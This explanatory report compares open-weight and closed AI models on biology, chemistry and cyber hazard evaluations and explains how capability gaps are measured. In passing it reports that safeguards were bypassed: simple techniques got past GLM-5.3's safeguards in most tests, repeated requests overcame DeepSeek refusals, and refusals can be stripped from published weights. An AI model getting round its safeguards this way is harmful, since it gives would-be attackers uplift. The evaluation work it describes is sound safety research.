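# The gap between open-weight and closed frontier models on biology, chemistry and cyber evaluations

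## What are open-weight and closed models being compared on?

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and commands for other software. Its skill comes from its parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are open-weight families. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed.

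The best open-weight models often score close to the best closed ones on tests of science, mathematics and coding. Skills that a person could use to cause mass harm deserve separate testing, most of which concerns biology, chemistry and hacking. Government institutes, independent evaluators and developers have tried to find out whether open-weight models are as close to closed ones in these areas.

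### Open and closed release

Many people say "open source" when they mean "open weight". In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, uses "open-source" for models whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available. Others use the term more loosely. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) uses it for Kimi K3, for which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights, a technical report and some of the training infrastructure. The weights matter for misuse because a person who has them can run the model without the training data.

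Running one of these models still takes powerful hardware; Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, tested a smaller open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on data-centre chips in its own cloud servers, so it did not need the service of Z.ai, the Beijing company that made the model. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, CAISI had to send queries to a cloud service.

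That difference determines who can intervene later. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor use, screen requests with separate filters, ban accounts, repair a safeguard after someone breaks it, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by AISI staff, points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. It also lists what users gain: private hosting that sends no data to the provider, freedom to adapt the model, a model to build on that no company can alter or retire, and kinds of safety research that need access to the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users can remove those refusals once the weights are public.

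"Frontier" means the most capable models released by a given date, so the frontier of June 2026 differs from the frontier of December. For example, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with a model AISI chose to represent the closed frontier of June. By the time of the test, Claude Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

"Released" can also mean different things. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It offers Claude Mythos 5 on restricted terms, and offers the general public the same underlying model with more safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models can have two release dates, because a developer may offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights.

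| Model | Developer | Type | Release | Weights public, if later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open-weight | August 5, 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | November 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Closed | December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Closed | February 5, 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | February 2026 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected organisations only | April 7, 2026 | |
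| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | April 23, 2026 | |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | About April 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | May 28, 2026 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Closed, restricted access | June 2026 | |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | June 16, 2026 | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | August 14, 2026 | |
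| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | October 23–24, 2026 | By November 5, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed, restricted access | November 9, 2026 | |

The date for DeepSeek V4-Pro is inferred from AISI's placement of the model five months after Claude Opus 4.5. The date for GLM-5.3 comes from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), which reported on Tuesday, August 18, that Z.ai had unveiled the model "on Friday".

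Press reports give two dates for the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported it on October 23, while AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) says the company announced it on Saturday, October 24. Time zones probably explain the difference, since it was past 2 a.m. on October 24 in Beijing when Constantin's story appeared. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that they were out.

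### General benchmarks and hazard evaluations

A general benchmark is a test of broad skill that was not chosen for its connection to misuse. CAISI's set for GLM-5.2 is typical. It included GPQA-Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified and competition mathematics problems. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from public software projects, which the model must fix by changing the code. When developers of open-weight models say they have caught up, they usually mean on tests of this kind. For example, in its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot compared the model with its rivals on 14 coding, science and knowledge-work evaluations.

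A hazard evaluation is a test chosen because success on it is relevant to misuse. Its subject matter may overlap with that of a general benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, for example, contains plenty of biology, but a high score on it shows only that a model can reason about hard science questions. The score is weak evidence of whether the model could help somebody make a dangerous experiment work.

In biology and chemistry, the worry is that models make it easier for people without specialist training to do risky research. AISI tests the two subjects side by side, covering scientific knowledge, designing genetic material, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. Cyber evaluations cover finding software flaws, exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They also cover attacks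 on websites, weaknesses in cryptography, and combining such steps into an intrusion.

Cyber tests can come closer to the real act than biology or chemistry tests can. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so testers can build a network and let a model attack it. A biological or chemical task ends with someone handling materials in a laboratory, and most tests stop well before that point. A high score in cyber is therefore more direct evidence of danger than a high score in biology or chemistry.

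### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are sets of knowledge questions. AISI has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and how to read the output of scientific software. Specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored only 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. These tests are quick to run and make it easy to compare models, but they measure what a model knows, and a lack of knowledge may not be what stops an untrained person from causing harm.

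Other tests are meant to measure how well a model can help with laboratory work. In one type, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a procedure, and a second language model grades it from 1 to 10 against a rubric. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI checked the rubric by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Troubleshooting tests present a failed experiment and compare the model's advice with that of human experts. Much practical laboratory skill lies in diagnosing failures, so these tests are probably more relevant to misuse than question sets are.

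Other tests have the model carry out a task using tools. In one AISI biology task, the model must design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, and can use web search and bioinformatics software. The easier version gives the model the database keys for the sequences it needs, while in the harder version it must work out which sequences to fetch.

There are more equivalent tests for cyber. AISI compares models over time on 70 short tasks at four levels, from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. Only eight tasks are at the expert level, so each accounts for more than twelve percentage points of a model's expert score.

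CAISI relies heavily on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attacks are scored on a scale of 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. ExploitBench tests exploit development in depth, but only in one piece of software. It doesn't test whether models can find flaws, and it hardly covers most other hacking skills.

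A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model must attack through many linked steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI usually averages the results of ten runs.

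Cyber ranges look the most like real intrusions, but AISI acknowledges that nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure that a path to the end exists. A stalled run is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, and the record of completed steps doesn't show which.

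Other researchers can rerun ExploitBench, but they cannot repeat the tests on AISI's most sensitive tasks, because AISI withholds the details to prevent misuse.

### Capability, willingness and uplift

Evaluations can measure what a model can do, which requests it complies with, or how much it helps a real person. These need separate measurements because a model can rank high on one and low on another, but discussions of dangerous models often treat them as the same.

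Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Refusals make it harder to measure, because a model that declines a task scores zero whether or not it could have done it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore used versions of the American closed models with the developers' filters disabled. The public cannot use these versions, but they are the right ones for measuring a gap in skill, since refusals would lower the closed models' scores and make open-weight models look closer than they are. Disabling filters does not fully correct for refusals. In its GLM-5.2 work, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left the refusals trained into every model, open or closed.

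Willingness is whether a model goes along with a request. CAISI tests it on the versions the public gets, and one of its tests consists of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Willingness can depend a great deal on how a request is framed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks that came without a stated bad purpose. Complying with a request also does not show that a model can do the task well. When CAISI asks models sensitive biology questions, it records whether they answer and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

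The same caution applies to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The paper reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. This result measures how readily the model complies under pressure. The paper separately assesses how well the model builds attacks, and neither result can be used in place of the other.

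Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Measuring it takes a trial in which some participants use the model and others have only another resource, such as the internet. AISI ran such a comparison with people who had no scientific background and had to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a success rate of one fifth in the internet group would correspond to a little over half in the model group. Participants only had to write the protocol, and carrying it out in a laboratory is a further hurdle.

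Uplift is the measure closest to actual harm and the slowest to obtain. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI published compare capability, with some tests of willingness, and include no human trials.

### The gap as preparation time

Institutes track the gap mainly because it measures how long defenders have to prepare. When a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, its developer can still restrict who uses it and watch for abuse, but nobody can do this once an open-weight model has the same skill. In July 2026 AISI put the gap for hacking at four to seven months, and it treats this interval as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic used the window deliberately when it restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that the participants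 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. For this purpose the gap ends when the weights are released, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly two weeks after launch. The window also gives less protection than its length suggests, because defenders without access to the closed model cannot use it to prepare, and some attackers may not have to wait, since AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

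## How is the gap measured?

Evaluators express the gap as a difference in test scores, as a lag in months, or as a distance on a statistical scale that combines many tests. The same two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. All three measures also depend on the dates, settings and tasks the evaluators choose.

### Differences in score

The simplest method is to give two models the same test and subtract one score from the other. If a closed model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and an open-weight model solves 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap may be different on other tasks. The same two models might both score above 95% on an easier set, or near zero on a much harder one, and in either case the gap would almost disappear.

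*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, seemed about equally good at hacking in spring 2026. This was partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. Some of the early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed Mythos Preview well ahead.

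The highest possible score on a test can be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, asks models to turn each flaw into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choosing. Its creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks. A raw score of 60% then counts as 92%, which leaves little room for another model to score higher.

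### Lag in months

Testers measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026 AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short hacking tasks, then matched the open-weight models to closed ones with comparable success rates, which involves some judgement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies a stricter rule to a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high or higher.

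A gap measured in months is easy to understand and relevant to how long defenders have to prepare. But a four-month lag means only that the best open-weight models now perform about as well as closed models did four months ago. They may take much longer than four months to match today's best closed models, and nobody can measure that time until they do. AISI likewise says its own result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

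The lag also depends on which dates one uses, even for the same pair of models. By Raschka's rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. Moonshot had offered Kimi through its own service since about October 24, and counting to that date instead gives 53 days. Raschka also reports a lag of 93 days as of December 3, counting up to that date because no open-weight model had done better since.

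AISI matched Kimi K3.1 Pro with a different closed model, Claude Mythos 5, on its newer cyber ranges. Mythos 5 came out on June 9, so the lag is about four and a half months if measured to Kimi's launch and nearly five if measured to the release of its weights. The lag for GLM-5.3 also depends on which date is used. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, but KrASIA reported that the company would delay the public release by about two weeks for more security checks. A two-week difference matters much more when the lag is two months than when it is seven.

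The preparation window ends when the weights come out, but its start is less clear. Counting only publicly available closed models would leave out Mythos Preview, even though the selected defenders who received it could start preparing in April.

Neither rule counts unreleased closed models, though Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on how Chinese laboratories keep up, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If that is right, comparing release dates understates how far open developers trail closed ones in what they can build. The delay matters less for the preparation window, because outside defenders can't use an unreleased model either.

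### Distance on a common scale

Item response theory is a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI applies it to language models in the simplest form, with one number for each model's ability and one for each task's difficulty. On the scale of CAISI's charts, the chance that a model solves a task is

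P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, both in points. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and under this formula they equal 10^((a − d)/400). The constant 400 sets the scale, so a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds on any task. For example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5 and solves the task 2.5/3.5 of the time, or about 71%. Another 400 points raise the odds to 25 and the success rate to about 96%, which is about half the gain in percentage points that the first 400 produced.

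The scale corrects for the way scores bunch together near the top and bottom of a test. On tasks of equal difficulty, going from 45% to 50% takes about 35 points of ability, while going from 94% to 99% takes about 320.

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit a grid of the models' results on the tasks. A task that only strong models solve is rated as hard, and a model that solves hard tasks is rated as able. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. For instance, CAISI had run DeepSeek V4-Pro on only part of one hacking benchmark, and used the method to estimate its full score. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful; adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

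CAISI fitted one scale for overall capability, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and a separate one for cyber. The cyber scale uses only four benchmarks, which are ExploitBench, a set of 285 hacking puzzles called CTF-Archive, and two older benchmarks. Ability scores on the two scales can't be compared with each other.

The same chart shows both the gap in points, which is the vertical distance between an open-weight model and the newest closed model, and the lag, which is the horizontal distance from the open-weight model back to the date when closed models reached the same score. CAISI used the chart to describe a lag when it named the earlier American models that GLM-5.2 resembled.

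The simple formula assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply, and that a single number can sum up a model's ability. A model that is excellent at cryptography but poor at attacking websites gets a middling number that describes neither skill. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on scales of this kind, argues that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of capability. Four hundred points have an exact meaning in odds of solving tasks like those in the test, but they don't translate into a fixed amount of extra danger.

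### How Epoch AI builds its indices

Epoch AI publishes the other scale that writers on open-weight models often cite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical approach behind it, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The index works with a model's average score on a whole benchmark, whereas CAISI works with single tasks. It also adds a third quantity to ability and difficulty, a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

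expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A steep slope means that scores climb quickly from low to high as capability rises. Epoch AI's example is a pair of benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

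Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together using Bayesian methods, and reports the average and a 90% interval of the plausible values for each. The estimates allow for some benchmarks being noisier than others. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% of the possible range to enter the index, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of its relative ability. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a point on its index is a different unit from a point on CAISI's scale. An eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

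A general index can miss the skills that matter in a hazard domain. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on such an index despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI therefore built a separate index for hacking, the Cyber-ECI, from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development.

Epoch AI took some of the scores in this cyber index from public leaderboards, read others off AISI's published graphs, and copied others from the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta release with their models. Most of the scores come from a single attempt per task, but OpenAI's hacking puzzles allow 12 attempts, its cyber ranges 16, and an Anthropic test on digital contracts eight. The method can partly correct for this by treating a test that allows more attempts as an easier one. It cannot fully correct for a developer that tests its own models under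 better conditions than other developers' models, so the index is best at showing large differences.

### Why the measures can disagree

In this invented example, closed models improve by 50 points a month on a scale like CAISI's, with releases scoring 1,000 in January, 1,100 in March and 1,200 in May, before the July release jumps to 1,600. Open-weight models also improve by 50 points a month, reaching 1,000 in May and 1,100 in July. The last two rows show success rates on an easy test (difficulty 700) and a hard one (difficulty 1,300).

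| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Newest closed model | 1,200 points | 1,600 points |
| Newest open-weight model | 1,000 points | 1,100 points |
| Lag | 4 months, to January's closed model | 4 months, to March's closed model |
| Distance to the newest closed model | 200 points | 500 points |
| Easy test, closed against open | 94.7% against 84.9% | 99.4% against 90.9% |
| Hard test, closed against open | 36.0% against 15.1% | 84.9% against 24.0% |

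Between May and July, the lag stays at four months while the distance more than doubles. The difference in scores shrinks from 9.8 to 8.5 percentage points on the easy test and triples on the hard one. Whether the gap narrowed, held steady or grew therefore depends on the measure and the test.

The jump eventually increases the lag. If open-weight models kept gaining 50 points a month, they would not reach 1,600 points until the following May, when their lag would be ten months. A steady lag soon after a jump is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are keeping up.

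Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. On the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

Published figures for general capability are also inconsistent. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. Some of the difference probably comes from how the matching closed model is chosen, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's data for that spring, had an estimated score of 151.6, with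 an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, at 158.2, falls inside that interval, although part of the uncertainty is common to all the models, so the gap between two models is known more precisely than either score.

### What biases a comparison

Even with a good scale and agreed dates, the measured gap depends on how the testers ran the models, and it can be larger or smaller than the real difference in skill.

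**Elicitation.** Testers who put little effort into an open-weight model will underrate it and so overstate the gap. AISI says that its July results probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly, because it did not specially tune its setup to them. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than the whole spread among the leading models on those tests. An attacker with the weights can go further than either institute did and train the model on material from the hazard domain.

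**Safeguards and refusals.** CAISI and AISI tested closed models with their safeguards turned off where they could, so the gap they report is a difference in capability. For someone who can get only the public version of a closed model, the difference in usable help may be much smaller, or may even favour the open-weight model.

The refusals trained into the models remain, and they lower the score of whichever model refuses more. A model that would solve 60% of a set of tasks but refuses one attempt in ten scores 54%, which is about 43 points lower on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times. Repetition doesn't help if a model always refuses. In biology, trained-in refusals probably lower the closed models' scores more, since the American models in CAISI's safeguard tests answered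 sensitive biology questions less often than GLM-5.2 did. Counting those refusals as failures would understate the gap.

Allowing more attempts per task can widen or narrow the gap between two models' scores. Suppose one model solves a task on 5% of attempts and another on 20%. If each gets five independent attempts and any success counts, their scores rise to 23% and 67%, and the gap grows from 15 points to about 45. If the models instead succeed on 50% and 80% of attempts, both score above 96% with five attempts, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to about three.

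Token limits tend to hide the advantage of models that can keep making progress on long tasks. On AISI's main cyber range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, so a much lower limit would have made the two look equal. To check its short tasks for this problem, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task and used its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

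CAISI set tighter limits. It allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and, on several other tests, 500,000 or one million weighted tokens, where text the model writes counts in full and text it reads counts for less. The models also differ in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could therefore use about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek's model, which a comparison at equal token limits doesn't account for.

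**Compressed weights.** To reduce the cost of running large models, operators often store each parameter with fewer bits. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. Compression can weaken a model, which would make the measured gap too large. To check for this, CAISI reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published for GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. The match suggests that compression did little harm on short questions, but it is weaker evidence about long hacking tasks, where small errors can accumulate.

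A model that saw a test's questions or answers during training will score higher than its skill warrants. This can happen by accident, because public benchmarks circulate online, or because developers train their models towards the tests. If open-weight models benefit more than closed ones, the measured gap will be too small, and there are signs that this sometimes happens. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and never published. PortBench tests different skills from Z.ai's benchmarks, so leakage may not fully explain the discrepancy. AISI's cyber results are safer from this bias than CAISI's, because AISI keeps its most sensitive hacking tasks private, while both of CAISI's current cyber benchmarks are public.

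Chance affects scores more when a test has few tasks. If a model has an even chance on each of 70 independent tasks, its score will typically differ from its true level by about six percentage points. With eight tasks, the number at AISI's expert level, the typical error is about 18 points. Chance can make the measured gap too large or too small, and evaluators can easily call two models "comparable" when the test was too small to separate them. For this reason, AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks.

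## Does a tie on general benchmarks carry over to hazardous tasks?

In July 2026, CAISI measured the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The near tie on science questions also did not carry over to a harmless programming test, so open-weight models may fall behind on difficult tasks in general rather than on hazardous ones in particular.

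### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests

Scores in the table are percentages. The figures in brackets are each closed model's lead over GLM-5.2, converted to points on CAISI's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 (+36) | 90.9 (−11) | 95.5 (+120) |
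| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems with short answers | 74.5 | 83.0 (+89) | 79.5 (+49) | 79.0 (+44) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 (+180) | 87.1 (+138) | 81.0 (+58) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 (+300) | 60.7 (+134) | 78.0 (+278) |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 (+188) | 48.4 (+64) | 70.5 (+227) |
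| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 (+276) | 38.1 (+142) | 40.7 (+161) |

Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 36 points on GPQA-Diamond to 276 on ExploitBench, which means its odds of success rise from 1.2 times GLM-5.2's to about five times. This conversion is only illustrative, because CAISI's scale suits tasks that a model either solves or fails, whereas ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 reached an average of 3.4 of the 16 achievements per flaw and Mythos Preview reached 9.2, but a model can reach several of the early ones without building a working attack. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified scores are also shares, in their case the share of test cases passed.

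The GPQA scores are too imprecise to establish a tie. Each has a standard error of about two percentage points, and this close to full marks, a difference of that size converts to many points on CAISI's scale. The result is compatible with a tie, but also with a true lead of 150 points for Mythos Preview. CAISI's three mathematics tests, which the table leaves out, are even less informative because all the models scored 95% or more. On one of them, Mythos Preview's 99.5% against GLM-5.2's 98.6% converts to a lead of 180 points, while on another GLM-5.2 leads by about 150 points.

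FrontierScience is better evidence than GPQA that GLM-5.2 is close to the frontier in science, because no model was near full marks on it. The closed models led by 44 to 89 points, much less than on ExploitBench. So GPQA being nearly saturated doesn't fully explain why the gap is smaller on science questions than on attacks.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview makes the contrast look bigger. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking when it came out, and Epoch AI names ExploitBench among the tests on which it made large gains. GLM-5.2 trailed the two closed models that the general public could use by 142 and 161 points on ExploitBench, a little over half its gap to Mythos Preview. Closed models have since improved. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at about 70% on ExploitBench,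 though the test conditions may differ from CAISI's.

### Hazardous tasks or difficult tasks?

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI counts how many hidden test cases the new program passes. The task has no particular connection to hacking, yet Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by about 300 points. This was slightly more than its lead on ExploitBench, but the difference between the two leads is within the margins of error.

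The result holds without Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 led by about as much on PortBench as on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 led by far more on PortBench. Both tests rank the four models in the same order, while GPQA-Diamond puts GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.8. In this small group, a harmless programming test predicted skill at building attacks better than a science test did.

PortBench and ExploitBench both require the model to write code, run it and correct its mistakes over many steps. PortBench is also unpublished, so developers cannot have trained on its tasks. Either property could explain why open-weight models do badly on it. But ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, and GLM-5.2 trailed on both, so unfamiliar tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

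Results for another open-weight model suggest that long tasks cannot be the whole explanation either. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on a suite that included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, in a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 46% of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79%, a gap of about 260 points. The gap was also about 260 points on PortBench and nearly 290 on CTF-Archive, although DeepSeek's CTF-Archive score was partly an estimate. It was only about 50 points on FrontierScience. On GPQA-Diamond it was roughly 150, but both scores were again near the ceiling.

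In these results, open-weight models come closest to closed ones on public tests made of short questions, and fall further behind when the task is long, unpublished or both. Hacking tests happen to consist of long tasks. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since it comes from two open-weight models and only one or two tests of each kind. But AISI found something similar within hacking, where the closed model it matched to GLM-5.2 was older for long cyber ranges than for short tasks.

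CAISI's older evaluations show the same strengths and weaknesses. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber.

CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's cyber tests were CVE-Bench, in which models attack websites with known flaws, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions.

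| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 42.6 |
| CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 | 49.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, on science and mathematics but lost to it on both hacking tests, CVE-Bench and Cybench. On CAISI's scale, it trailed by 117 points on CVE-Bench, 49 on Cybench and 77 on ordinary software repair. Again, the open-weight model was no weaker at hacking than at harmless coding.

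The comparison with GPT-5 suggests the opposite. GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by only about 50 points on software repair but by nearly 250 on Cybench. This is the best evidence in CAISI's results for a gap specific to hacking, though it rests on 40 puzzles, and GPT-5's lead on CVE-Bench was less than half as large. GPT-5 may simply have been unusually good at such puzzles, since it also beat Claude Opus 4 on them by a wide margin. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench too, despite scoring more than twelve percentage points lower on GPQA.

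### Comparing the lags in months

GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by fewer months in cyber capability than in overall capability. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier. The wide gap on ExploitBench is compatible with this, because Mythos Preview's leap in April widened the difference in scores without affecting the lag.

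On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6, its closest match in hacking, by almost 130 points, based on the 60% that Opus 4.6 scored in CAISI's April tests. On CTF-Archive, where Opus 4.6 scored 46%, the gap was only about 50 points.

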